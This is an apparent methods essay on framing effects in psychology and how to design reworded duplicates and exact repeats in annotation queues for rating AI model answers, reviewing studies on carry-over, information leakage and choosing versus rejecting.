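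This makes disguising duplicates less urgent if the aim is only to learn whether a wording effect exists, but the effect may still be smaller when people see both versions. Aczel and colleagues also suggest that participants may not regard the two versions as identical, in which case different answers would be a poor measure of irrationality.

*Framing, Fast and Slow* (Lawson, Larrick and colleagues) compared opposite ends of the continuum with a much larger sample. Its 1,846 participants answered both versions of 12 problems in two sessions at least 24 hours apart. Some saw one version of every problem in each session. The others saw both versions side by side, for half the problems in each session. In one problem, participants rated how healthy a man who loves dessert is. He gets 80% of his calories from other foods in one version and 20% of his calories from desserts in the other.

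People who saw both versions together were more consistent. To find out why, Lawson and colleagues ran another study in which they varied the order of the two versions. When the gains version came first, more people chose the certain option in both versions. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people anchored on the version they read first and made their second answer match their first.

This is the most direct evidence on whether people correct themselves when they see both versions, because nobody had to remember an earlier session. If participants had compared the descriptions and reached a considered view, the order on the page should have made little difference. But the source is a conference poster that doesn't give the size of the order effect, and some of its 12 problems change more than the wording, for example by adding a decoy option.

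LeBoeuf and Shafir think comparison may not be enough because people who know both descriptions of a problem usually can't merge them and are pulled back and forth. They liken this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that appears to face first one way and then the other, even to someone who knows that both views are possible. Combining the descriptions for people may work better. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the framing effect disappeared when the description of the program with a certain outcome said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. He adds that it is unclear whether the effect disappeared because the description used both kinds of wording or because it gave both numbers.

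A longer delay should make it harder to repeat an answer. In *A New Look at Framing Effects* (2002), Levin, Gaeth and colleagues gave 102 people both versions of several problems in two sessions one week apart. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that need for cognition had no relation to consistency in that study. This fits their view that thoughtful people are more consistent only when they can tell they have seen the problem before. But a study of 102 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.27 or larger, so this one could have missed a modest relation.

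Lawson and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who did well on tests of numeracy and cognitive reflection (the ability to reject a tempting wrong answer) were more consistent even when they saw the versions on different days. These people may resist the wording, but they may also remember better from one day to the next or make fewer random errors. Repeating items with identical wording would help separate random error from the other two explanations.

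### Effect sizes in the two designs

The difference between the designs has been known for decades. In *How information frame influences risky decisions* (1987), Levin, Johnson and Davis gave each person three versions of a task that asked whether they would take a series of gambles. The first version a person received had a significant effect, with the most favorable evaluations under positive wording and the least favorable under negative wording. When the researchers analyzed the answers to all three versions, they found no significant framing effect. They concluded that the effect of the initial wording persisted after the wording changed.

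*A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) pooled 151 effects from 51 articles published between 1997 and 2003. It reported Cohen's d, calculated with the same kind of standard deviation for both designs, so the figures are comparable.

| Type of problem | Between-subjects | Within-subject |
|---|---|---|
| Certain result or gamble | 0.50 (72 effects) | 0.18 (15 effects) |
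| Attribute framing | 0.24 (28 effects) | 0.51 (2 effects) |

For choices between a certain result and a gamble, the within-subject effect was about a third as large as the between-subject effect, a statistically significant difference. For attribute framing, the within-subject effect was larger, but the difference wasn't significant and there were only two within-subject effects to compare.

The first row is still not a clean estimate of carry-over, because the experiments were not randomly assigned to a design. Those that used a within-subject design may also have used different problems or participants. The 15 within-subject effects also varied far more than chance would predict, which makes their average hard to interpret. First and second answers from the same people are better evidence because the problem and the participants stay the same. If the wording had no effect on second answers,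 the net shift would be exactly 50% of the first-answer gap. It was 44% in LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem and 57% in Lambdin and Shaffer's.

A larger meta-analysis that Kühberger published with Steiger in 2018 is less useful here. Kühberger reports an overall d of 0.52 after correction for unpublished studies. The effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on features of the experiments, including whether the design was between- or within-subject. But that range covers all the features together, so it doesn't show how much the design contributed. Kühberger's reading is that such features changed the size of the effect without eliminating it.

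Wyszynski and Diederich's data show that a substantial wording effect can persist in a within-subject design when individual items are hard to remember. Each student made 480 choices in a task modeled on the disease problem, with a limit of one or three seconds per choice. The probabilities varied, as did the number of people at risk (from about 20 to about 8,000), and the same problems appeared in terms of both survival and death. The researchers excluded 12 of the 55 students for failing attention checks. The others chose the gamble in about 60% of the trials about deaths and about 40% of those about survival. That gap of about 20 points is close to the 22 points that Kühberger reports from a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems.

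An annotation queue may be more like this task than like a questionnaire with two memorable problems, because a rater who judges hundreds of short, similar answers is less likely to remember her earlier choices. But the experiment's time limits were much tighter than those in most rating work, which may have enlarged the effect. A distinctive item, such as an answer that recommends bleach for a red wine stain, would also be easier to remember than one set of survival odds among hundreds.

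### Moral judgments and expert judges

Research on moral judgment has relied heavily on comparisons between groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such comparisons can't accurately estimate how much framing affects people's moral judgments.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect on people who saw both versions. They conclude that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable. Seeing both versions evidently didn't remove the problem. The finding is relevant to rating work because many items require raters to judge whether an answer is harmful or fair, which is closer to a moral judgment than to a bet on a lottery.

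Moral judgments may also flip because of ordinary instability. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), a later paper by the same two researchers, studies how much such judgments change over time. Any within-subject test needs a baseline measure of this change, for the same reason that an annotation queue needs exact repeats.

An earlier moral judgment can also influence a later one when the two cases are only similar. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) describe experiments in which professional philosophers and other people judged pairs of moral dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, where someone must decide whether to let a runaway trolley kill several people or to sacrifice one person to save them. Reversing the order of the dilemmas changed participants' responses, and the philosophers shifted as much as the others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found that even expertise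 on the specific issues didn't appear to reduce order or framing effects for these types of dilemma. Hiring specialists may therefore not prevent carry-over. A rater's answer to a reworded duplicate may depend on both the original and similar items she judged in between.

### One dataset for both comparisons

Comparing groups and comparing one person's two answers address different questions, so neither is a faulty version of the other. A project that randomizes the order of the wordings can collect both answers from each rater and make both comparisons. Lambdin and Shaffer recommend this as the default for subjective judgments.

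| Answers used | What they estimate | LeBoeuf and Shafir's disease problem |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only | The effect of wording on people who have seen one version | 32-point gap |
| Second answers only | The effect of wording on people who have already answered the other version | −4-point gap |
| Both answers from each person | How often people give conflicting answers, and in which direction | 28% flip; net shift of 14 points |

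First-response analysis uses only each rater's first answer. It gives the better estimate of how wording affects ordinary training data, because a rater normally judges an item once. Researchers need the pairs to find out who flips and on which items. Piñon and Gambara call for more within-subject studies so that researchers can compare people who answer coherently with people who don't. That comparison has to allow for carry-over, since the coherent group will include people who repeated a swayed answer. The flip rate also tends to underestimate how many raters the wording could sway.

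Analyzing only first responses discards half of the answers, along with the greater statistical power that Lambdin and Shaffer list among the advantages of a within-subject design. Comparing each person with herself removes much of the random variation between people, but carry-over can cancel this advantage by shrinking the effect. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's election problem, the first answers differed by 16 points between wordings, with a standard error of about 6, which is clear evidence of an effect. Comparing each person's two answers reduced the standard error to less than 4 points, but the net shift was only about 5. A researcher who looked only at these pairs couldn't have ruled out that the wording had no effect.

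In a small study, it is risky to test for carry-over first and then combine all the answers if the test finds none. Lambdin and Shaffer had about 45 students for each order, so a second-answer gap far smaller than the first could still fall within sampling error. Reporting the two gaps separately avoids having to decide whether to combine the answers.

Both calculations depend on randomizing which wording comes first for each item. If every rater sees the original wording first, there are no first answers to the reworded version for comparison. The pairs would still show flips, but a rater who had become stricter during the day would look the same as one who had reacted to the new wording.

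## When are two wordings really equivalent?

A rater who changes her answer when the wording changes has contradicted herself only if both wordings mean the same thing. In the disease problem, 600 minus 200 is 400, so both descriptions fit the same outcome. Even so, a reader may learn something from one description that she can't learn from the other, or she may take the numbers in a sense the author didn't intend. Either would give her a reason to answer differently.

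### What a choice of words gives away

People usually have a reason for choosing one wording over another, and listeners can guess at it. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that framing research had overlooked this. They call two wordings information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. If that choice does leak relevant information, different answers to the two wordings don't show that anyone is irrational.

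Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how this could work for ground beef. "75% lean" suggests that ground beef is typically less lean, while "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. A shopper who doesn't know what is typical has good reason to think better of the first package. Fisher (2020) discusses the same idea in terms of reference points. The two labels describe the same fat content but may imply different standards for judging it.

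The prompt about the surgeon has this weakness. A user who writes that an operation "fails in 10 of 100 patients" may be frightened, or may have heard that 10 is a lot. A rater who notices this has a good reason to mark down a breezy reply, so her 4 and her 2 may not conflict. Adding the usual success rate to both prompts would remove the guesswork about what is normal, but not the hint about the user's mood. To remove that hint, the designer could move the figure from the user's message to an accompanying hospital fact sheet.

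Leong (2017) contrasts information leakage with two other explanations of the ground beef result, both of which treat the effect as a bias. In one, "lean" brings up pleasant associations. In the other, people who read "lean" start by retrieving favorable evidence and so end up with more of it. All three accounts predict higher ratings for beef described as lean, so we can't tell from the ratings which is right. But leakage works only if the reader is unsure about something relevant and thinks the speaker chose the words. If a rater knows the usual figure and knows that a computer chose the wording at random, she has little left to infer, and a flip is harder to justify. Clear numbers alone don't rule out leakage. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) apply the account even to a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing.

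It also matters where the leak occurs. If the hint is in the user's prompt, the reward model receives it too, and the developer may want the two wordings to get different scores. If the hint is in the question put to the rater, the reward model never receives it. The wording has then shifted the label, even if the rater's inference was sensible.

### Exactly 200, or at least 200?

The psychologist David Mandel has raised a different objection to the disease problem. English speakers often use a plain number as a minimum. Someone who says she has $20 for lunch may well have $25. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the certain program saves 200 or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average, so the certain program is better. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain program saves at most 200, so the gamble is better. A reader who takes both numbers as minimums and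 wants to save the most people should switch programs when the wording changes, as the majority did.

Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, also suspected that readers and researchers understood the problem differently. They doubted that people infer 400 deaths from 200 lives saved when the text doesn't explain the connection. They gave 320 students eight problems about lives or property, with either positive or negative wording throughout. Half the students read only the numbers, while the other half also read why some losses were unavoidable. In the disease problem, for example, there was enough medicine to save only 200 of the 600 patients, and dividing it among everyone gave a one-third chance of saving them all.

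| Version | Certain option, positive wording | Certain option, negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 64% | 36% |
| Numbers with an explanation | 48% | 46% |

Jou and colleagues conclude that the explanation eliminated the framing effect by making the link between gains and losses clear. But "only 200" also rules out "at least 200", so the disease version fits Mandel's account as well. Alternatively, the explanation may have counteracted a real bias without correcting any misunderstanding, because it reminded students of the losses when the wording described gains. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

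Mandel's objection is weaker when the outcomes have already been counted, because it would be odd to read "90 of 100 patients lived" as "90 or more". In reworded duplicates, adding "exactly" easily fixes the problem, since neither "exactly 8 of the 10 claims are correct" nor "exactly 2 of the 10 claims are incorrect" can be read as a minimum.

### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some flips even when the person knows that the two descriptions are equivalent. He argued in 2022 that it can be perfectly rational to value the same act differently under each description. In his example from Greek tragedy, which Kühberger summarizes, Agamemnon must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Killing her would be following Artemis's will, which is a reason to do it, but it would also be murdering his daughter, which is a reason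 not to.

Kühberger replies that nobody has to accept this argument, especially for equivalent wordings. It is presumably harder to defend liking a project described as having a 70% chance of success but disliking it when it is described as having a 30% chance of failure. Also, if Agamemnon knows both descriptions, he can weigh both reasons at once. The argument explains why he finds the choice painful, but not why his decision should depend on which description he heard last.

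The same problem arises in rating work. Suppose a model refuses to tell a user how to change the dose of a medicine. In one description of the item, the reply "protects the user from a dangerous mistake"; in another, it "withholds information the user asked for". A rater might score the reply high under the first and low under the second because she cares about both safety and candor. That is worth knowing, but the descriptions emphasize different considerations, so they aren't proper duplicates. Bermúdez's argument is a good reason to keep such loaded language out of a consistency check. It is a much weaker excuse for a rater whose score changes between "exactly 8 correct" and "exactly 2 incorrect".

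### Which answer is worse?

The reversed question is the hardest case for rating work. If a rater has to choose between two answers and can't report a tie, saying that A is better commits her to saying that B is worse. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, predicted that people wouldn't follow this logic. His compatibility hypothesis holds that people give more weight to advantages when choosing and to drawbacks when rejecting. They could therefore pick an option with many of both, which he called enriched, over a bland one when asked which to choose, and pick it again when asked which to reject.

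His best-known test asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, an extremely active social life and a lot of work-related travel. B was chosen by 64% of those asked who should get custody and by 55% of those asked who should be denied it. If the questions were true opposites, these shares would add up to about 100%, but they added up to 119%. The extra 19 points are the ordinary between-subjects gap between the 64% who favored B when awarding custody and the 45% who favored B by denying A.

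Later researchers couldn't reproduce the result with the same text. In Lambdin and Shaffer's study, B's two shares totaled only 102%. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, gave the problem to thousands of people in several countries. FORRT's replication database entry, *Choosing versus rejecting*, lists the effect in that project as small and in the opposite direction.

*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. The table shows the enriched option's combined share in the seven two-option problems.

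| Problem | Shafir | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | 119% | 102% |
| Vacation | 115% | 96% |
| College course | 110% | 95% |
| First pair of lotteries | 125% | 113% |
| Second pair of lotteries | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream | 117% | 103% |
| Election candidates | 113% | 80% |

Only the two pairs of lotteries showed effects like the original ones. The election problem and an eighth problem with three lotteries showed clear effects in the opposite direction, and the other four showed no reliable effect. The average effect across all eight was almost zero (d = −0.01).

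In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) reply that the old descriptions no longer mean what they used to. They asked 172 people to rate each parental trait from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive). Raters found several of Parent A's supposedly neutral traits attractive, including average working hours (2.0), a reasonable rapport with the child (2.4) and a relatively stable social life (2.6). Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the problem with traits for A that were closer to neutral. The enriched parent's combined share was 128% in one version, with 552 participants, and 119% in the other, with 564.

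These large, preregistered studies show that the effect can occur. They are weaker evidence that it disappeared because the traits had changed, because the original ratings no longer exist to compare with the new ones and the article reworks only one of the eight problems. An effect that depends on carefully balanced traits may also be rare in an annotation queue, where nobody has balanced the answers.

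Chandrashekar and colleagues favor a different explanation, accentuation. On this account, people feel more need to justify choosing something than rejecting it, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. The more attractive option should then have a combined share above 100%, whether or not it is the enriched one. Chandrashekar and colleagues also had participants rate how good each option was, and these ratings supported accentuation. A later commentary, *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024), compares the two sets of results and reaches the same conclusion.

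Simple misreading could produce the same pattern. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A, and a share e of those asked "Which is worse?" answer as if the question were "Which is better?" Then:

A's combined share = p + (1 − e)(1 − p) + ep = 1 + e(2p − 1)

If 70% prefer A and 10% misread the question, the total is 104%, although nobody's opinion has changed. In the three two-option problems with the clearest favorites in the 2021 study, between 20% and 27% of participants would have to misread the question to account for the whole excess over 100%, which is a lot. Chandrashekar and colleagues also found that excluding people by criteria such as failed attention checks didn't change their findings, so misreading probably isn't the full explanation. But Shafir and Cheek accept that simple response errors play a significant part.

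Reversing the question may also change how carefully people think. Sokolova and Krishna (2016), in *Take It or Leave It*, found that people were more likely to deliberate when they rejected options than when they chose them. More deliberation doesn't change what the question means, so a flip would still be an inconsistency, but the answer to "Which is worse?" might be the more careful one.

All this weakens the suggestion by Christian and colleagues that asking raters only for the better response makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. They rely on Shafir's vacation problem for the human side of their argument, but the 2021 study found no reliable effect there. Their formal tests of framing also covered only one-word answers, not the longer ones that raters usually compare. They did find that reward models don't treat "best" as the simple inverse of "worst". Many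 words scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, including "depends", scored well on both. Low scores on both aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a meaningless scrap of code is a bad answer to either question. Their suggestion remains plausible, and a developer could test it by asking one group of raters for the better answer and another for the worse.

Anyone who uses reversed questions as duplicates should include some pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong. A rater who picks the correct answer as the worse one has probably misread the question, and how often this happens gives an estimate of e.

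### Five ways to reword an item

Each common way of making a duplicate has its own likely flaw.

| Rewording | Example | Likeliest hidden difference |
|---|---|---|
| Valence switch | "8 of the 10 claims are correct" / "2 of the 10 claims are incorrect" | Each version hints at what is normal |
| Reversed question | "Which answer is better?" / "Which answer is worse?" | "Worse" can suggest that both answers are bad |
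| Swapped order | Answer A first / answer B first | The rater may take the first answer as the standard |
| Reversed scale | "This answer is safe" / "This answer is unsafe", with agreement from 1 to 5 | A rater can doubt both statements |
| Paraphrase | "How helpful is this answer?" / "How useful would this answer be to the user?" | The second version makes the rater think about a particular person |

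A valence switch works best when the quantity divides into exactly two parts. If one of ten claims can't be checked, "8 correct" no longer implies "2 incorrect".

Swapping the order of the two answers is usually the safest change because every word stays the same. If a rater's choice changes after the swap, that shows the influence of position rather than wording, so it belongs in a separate count. The swap does change the meaning if one answer refers to "the response above" or if the instructions call the first answer the current version.

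Designers can reverse a scale in two ways, and only the first reliably keeps the meaning. They can swap the labels, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. A score of x should then become 6 − x, so a rater who gave a 4 should now give a 2, though one used to high numbers being good may give another 4 out of habit. They can also replace the statement with its opposite, as in the table. But a rater who has no idea whether a mushroom recipe is safe might disagree with both "This answer is safe" and "This answer is unsafe", if she reads each as a claim that needs support.

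Opposite adjectives cause similar trouble in comparisons. Shafir and Cheek describe a 1999 study in which Americans compared Ronald Reagan with John Major, the former British prime minister. Reagan seemed more confident to 61% and more insecure to 71%, totaling 132%. The proposed explanation is that participants knew more about Reagan, so they found more evidence for either description. A long answer might seem both "clearer" and "more confusing" than a short one for the same reason. "Less clear" is a safer opposite of "clearer" because the rater is still judging clarity.

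Paraphrases are the hardest to check, since no rule connects the two versions. Replacing "helpful" with "useful" could change a rating, because a rater might call a kind reply to a grieving user helpful but hesitate to call it useful.

### Checking a pair before using it

The first check is whether the two wordings logically entail each other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Exactly 200 people will be saved" entails "at least 200 people will be saved", but the reverse fails because 250 might be saved. For a pair of questions, the designer can list the possible answers to each and check whether every answer commits the rater to one particular answer to the other question. The pair is ready only if she can write down a conversion rule, such as "better A = worse B" or "x becomes 6 − x", before collecting any ratings.

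Teams that generate thousands of paraphrases may want to replace this step with embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Software compares two of these lists, u and v, by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction. This helps to find texts on the same subject, but it can't establish equivalence. The score is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't show when one text entails the other but not the reverse. Words with opposite meanings also tend to appear in similar sentences, so "better" and "worse" can have similar embeddings. The simplest method averages the embeddings of individual words, which gives "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" a score of 1. Newer methods take word order into account, but a single number still doesn't show whether the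 remaining difference is a harmless synonym or a missing "not". Low scores can help to discard paraphrases that have drifted off the subject, as long as a person checks them first, because a sound valence switch may also score low.

Next, the pair should go to independent judges who did not write it and do not know what result the designer hopes for. They should be asked to describe a situation in which a careful person would answer the two versions differently, because asking "Do these mean the same?" invites a quick yes. Some pairs should be deliberately faulty, to catch judges who approve everything. If three randomly chosen judges all approve a pair, the share of people who would object could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. With ten judges the limit is 26%, and with twenty it is 14%.

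Judges who compare the versions side by side may miss what each one suggests on its own, so the third step is a pilot in which each person reads only one version. The pilot can test directly for information leakage. For example, one group reads that an operation succeeds in 90 of 100 patients, and the other reads that it fails in 10 of 100. Both groups then say whether the result is better than usual, worse than usual or about average. If their answers differ, participants are inferring something about what is normal from the wording.

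Pilot participants should come from the same population as the raters, and pilot results can go out of date. In ratings Shafir and Cheek collected in 2017, a lot of work-related travel seemed neutral in a parent, but by late 2022 it seemed negative. Their work is a good model for checking how people understand the materials, but a pilot shouldn't select pairs by how often people flip. Dropping every pair that produces flips would make the raters look consistent, and keeping only those pairs would make them look unreliable.

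As a last check, after the rating is finished, the researcher shows raters both versions together and asks whether they should get the same answer. This kind of follow-up question is associated with a 1993 study by the psychologist Deborah Frisch. It applies Tversky and Kahneman's standard, under which the chooser decides, on reflection, whether the versions are equivalent. A rater who answered the two versions differently but says the answers should match has been inconsistent by her own standard. If she says they should differ, her reason may reveal a difference that the designer and the judges missed.

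A rater who says that two wordings differ may also be making an excuse, since someone who has just learned that she gave the same reply a 4 and a 2 has a motive to find a difference. Researchers can also ask people who rated neither version whether the wordings differ, and compare the answers. If neither group sees a difference, the wordings are probably equivalent. Raters should be asked only after they have finished the whole queue, because they will learn from the question that some items were duplicates.

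## How should duplicates be placed in an annotation queue?

Once a pair of wordings has passed these checks, the designer puts one version into the queue as an ordinary item and adds the other later as a reframed duplicate. She also adds some exact repeats.

### Why some items should return unchanged

People can be quite inconsistent even when they see an identical question again within minutes. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, measured this in surveys that ask people to choose between two profiles, such as political candidates who differ in party and experience. Annotators face a similar choice when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. In 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents, people who faced an identical choice moments later picked the same profile only about 75% of the time.

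Clayton and colleagues treat these conflicts as random swaps, in which a person reports the opposite of what she prefers. If the chance of a swap, τ, is the same each time and the swaps are independent, two answers conflict with probability 2τ(1 − τ). Swaps in about 15% of answers would then produce a flip rate of 25%. A team that put only reframed duplicates in its queue and found 25% flips might conclude that a quarter of its raters' judgments depended on phrasing, even if phrasing had no effect.

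Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, studied a situation close to this one. They asked German speakers fluent in English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, half in German and half in English. At least two weeks later, the same people labeled the texts again. Half the texts came back in the same language, which provided the needed control, and half came back in translation. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, the analysis covers the 22 who answered every attention check correctly.

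People gave the same label to 76.9% of the translated texts and 72.3% of the unchanged ones, although the researchers had expected translation to make people less consistent. If we treat the translations as reframed duplicates, the flip rate was 23.1% on those and 27.7% on exact repeats, so the excess flip rate was about −5 points. Without the exact repeats, translation would have seemed an obvious explanation for the 23.1% flip rate. The sample is too small to show that translation makes people more consistent, but the results don't support the idea that language caused the flips.

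### The transaction test

Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues built a method around such a control in *The transaction test* (2026). They wanted to know whether dark patterns (web designs that steer people toward a particular choice) lead people to choose against their own preferences. They first asked 7,430 people in six European countries how much data protection was worth to them, on a scale from nothing to €5 or more. To hide their interest in privacy, they asked the same question about four other features, such as freedom from commercials.

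Each person then chose between an entertainment package that protected the customer's data and a cheaper one that sold the data to third parties. The researchers set the discount €2.50 below the value the person had placed on protection, so anyone who took the cheaper package contradicted their earlier answer. The packages' other features were the same but described in different words, so that the choice looked like a real comparison.

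Some people saw a plain page, which Bogliacino and colleagues call a placebo condition. Others saw a page with a dark pattern, such as one that hid the data terms behind three dots. In a second study of 409 people, the researchers assigned the values instead of asking for them. The table gives the share of people who made an inconsistent choice.

| Study and condition | Plain page | Altered page |
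|---|---|---|
| First study, with a reward for explaining the choice | 37.8% | 47.3% |
| First study, under time pressure | 45.5% | 50.9% |
| Second study, data terms hidden | 36.4% | 79.0% |
| Second study, emotional message for the cheaper package | 36.4% | 53.4% |
| Second study, same style of page promoting the protected package | 36.4% | 20.6% |

The plain page has the same role as exact repeats in a queue. Nearly half the people who saw a dark pattern in the first study chose inconsistently, but most of that inconsistency was also present with the plain page, and the dark patterns added only about 9 points. Bogliacino and colleagues stress that their test measures the change in inconsistency, not its level. This protects it from errors that affect both pages alike, including careless answers to the original questions about value. An altered version can also make people more consistent,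 as in the last row, so the direction of the effect can't be assumed.

A person who would choose inconsistently on the plain page can't become more inconsistent when she sees a dark pattern, so the comparison can miss an effect on her. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect this is why the effect was smaller under time pressure, when more people were already choosing inconsistently. Similarly, when raters already flip on many exact repeats, rewording can add fewer flips. A small excess flip rate among hurried raters is therefore weak evidence that they ignore wording.

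The experiment compared different people on different pages. An annotation queue can give every rater both kinds of duplicate, so a careless rater adds flips to both counts.

### Hidden duplicates in search, wine and translation

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, studied accidental duplicates in TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search engines in which assessors judge whether documents are relevant to a topic. Because of mirrored websites and repeated news stories, assessors had judged many near-identical documents twice. Among pairs in which the assessor called at least one document relevant, the two judgments conflicted 15% to 19% of the time, depending on the collection. In the largest collection, the figure rose from 19% to 24% when the researchers distinguished partly relevant from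 highly relevant documents. They suggest that future projects insert duplicates on purpose.

A project that hires experts should still include exact repeats, because experts can score identical items inconsistently. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports four years of tests in which each panel of four expert judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. About 10% of them kept their scores for the identical samples within one medal group, while another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

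In language technology, only machine translation researchers report repeated items with any regularity. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half were about machine translation, mostly human evaluations of its quality.

### Choosing the items

The items chosen for duplication should be representative of the whole queue. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend filling a pilot study with difficult cases, because these reveal problems in the guidelines. But filling the set of duplicates with difficult cases would distort an estimate of the flip rate. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 people label 200 items twice, two weeks apart, and the labels matched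 74.2% of the time. They had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary items from the same datasets would probably produce fewer flips.

Near-ties are a particular problem. In a companion experiment on lotteries, Bogliacino and colleagues found that people chose inconsistently about 45% of the time when they found the options almost equally attractive, with or without a dark pattern. The dark patterns made a difference only when the options were farther apart, with inconsistency at 32% on the neutral version and 38% on the altered ones. A set of duplicates made up of close calls would therefore produce many flips and reveal little about wording. A random draw from the queue avoids this, provided it roughly keeps the queue's mix of subjects. If a tenth of the queue is medical advice, about a tenth of the duplicates should be too.

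A random draw will include some items with no number to restate and no other obvious equivalent wording. If the designer skips them, her results apply only to items that can be reworded. She should then draw the exact repeats from those items too, because otherwise a difference in flip rates could come from the items rather than the wording. Rewording the rater's question instead of the item largely avoids this problem, since every item comes with the same question.

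The researcher writes the reworded versions, and independent judges check them before any rater sees them. The two model answers should appear in the same order at both showings, so that an effect of position isn't mistaken for an effect of wording.

The designer can rename a memorable user or town to make the second version harder to recognize, as LeBoeuf and Shafir did with their programs and candidates, though the results of Aczel and colleagues suggest that this is optional. If she changes names in the reframed duplicates, she should also change them in the exact repeats, even though the repeats will then no longer be strictly exact. Otherwise, the excess flip rate would include any effect of the new names. She should not change details that could affect the rating. In the question about red wine, for example, replacing a carpet with a white cotton shirt could turn the advice about bleach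 from bad to acceptable.

### How long to wait

The gap between duplicates should be long enough to limit carry-over but short enough that the rater's standards don't change. In all five TREC collections, inconsistent pairs lay farther apart in the judging order than consistent ones, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The clearest contrast was an average gap of 133 documents for inconsistent pairs and 32 for consistent ones. Scholer and colleagues found that assessors were more consistent when they had seen similar documents between the two showings, which probably reminded them of the original. A designer should therefore avoid placing other items about stain removal between the two showings of the carpet question.

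Published studies give little guidance on how long to wait before repeating an item. Of the 56 papers in the 2025 review, 15 don't give enough detail to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, and the rest waited from a few minutes to a year. Two studies compared several intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that inconsistency grew with time. Abercrombie and colleagues chose two weeks for their own experiment. Annotators also drop out during long waits, and only 16 of the 30 who began completed both rounds of all four tasks.

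If raters flip more often after a longer gap, they may have forgotten their earlier answers or changed their standards. Exact repeats help distinguish these explanations, because second scores will tend to be lower than first scores if raters have become stricter, while forgetting should produce extra flips in both directions. Klie and colleagues note that annotators are often unsure at first and settle down with practice, so the first few dozen items are a bad place for the first item of a pair.

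Whatever gap the designer chooses, both kinds of duplicate should have the same range of gaps and appear in the same parts of the queue. In the lottery experiment, for example, inconsistency on the neutral version fell from 41% in the early rounds to 33% in the later ones, while under dark patterns it stayed at about 40%. If the researchers had placed all the neutral choices early and all the dark patterns late, they might have found 41% inconsistency in both and concluded that the dark patterns had no effect.

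Even when the gaps match, a rater may recognize an unchanged item more easily than a reworded one and repeat her answer for that reason. The flip rate on exact repeats would then be too low and the excess flip rate too high. The bilingual experiment showed no sign of this after two weeks, as people flipped slightly more on the unchanged texts. The risk is greater over a single day. If flips on exact repeats increase much faster with the gap than flips on reframed duplicates, recognition is a likely reason.

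For all of these checks, the software should log the wording of each showing, its position in the queue, the time, how long the rater took and the item rated just before. Scholer and colleagues had only the order of the documents, so they couldn't tell when an assessor had taken a break. The preceding item matters because raters tend to repeat their previous judgment. In the largest TREC collection, assessors judged 20% of documents relevant overall, but 42% of those that came straight after a relevant one. This might be because similar documents were next to each other, though the tendency also appeared in an analysis of duplicates that assessors had judged inconsistently. Placing duplicates at random keeps either kind of duplicate from regularly following good answers or bad ones.

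### Forty raters with 400 items each

Suppose 40 raters each judge 400 items, for a total of 16,000 ratings. Putting 10 reframed duplicates and 10 exact repeats in each queue adds 800 ratings, or 5%, and yields 400 pairs of each kind.

She can get these from 100 items, each in the queues of at least eight raters. For each item, she randomly assigns two of the eight raters to each of the four sequences in the table, while keeping every rater's totals equal.

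| First showing | Second showing | Kind of pair | Pairs per rater | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | Reworded | Reframed duplicate | 5 | 200 |
| Reworded | Usual wording | Reframed duplicate | 5 | 200 |
| Usual wording | Usual wording | Exact repeat | 5 | 200 |
| Reworded | Reworded | Exact repeat | 5 | 200 |

The same 100 items supply both kinds of pair, so a difficult item raises both flip rates. The layout repeats the reworded version as well as the usual one because, if the new wording is harder to understand, raters will be less consistent whenever they see it, and that inconsistency could be mistaken for an effect of changing the wording. The layout also provides 800 first answers, half to each wording, for a first-response analysis.

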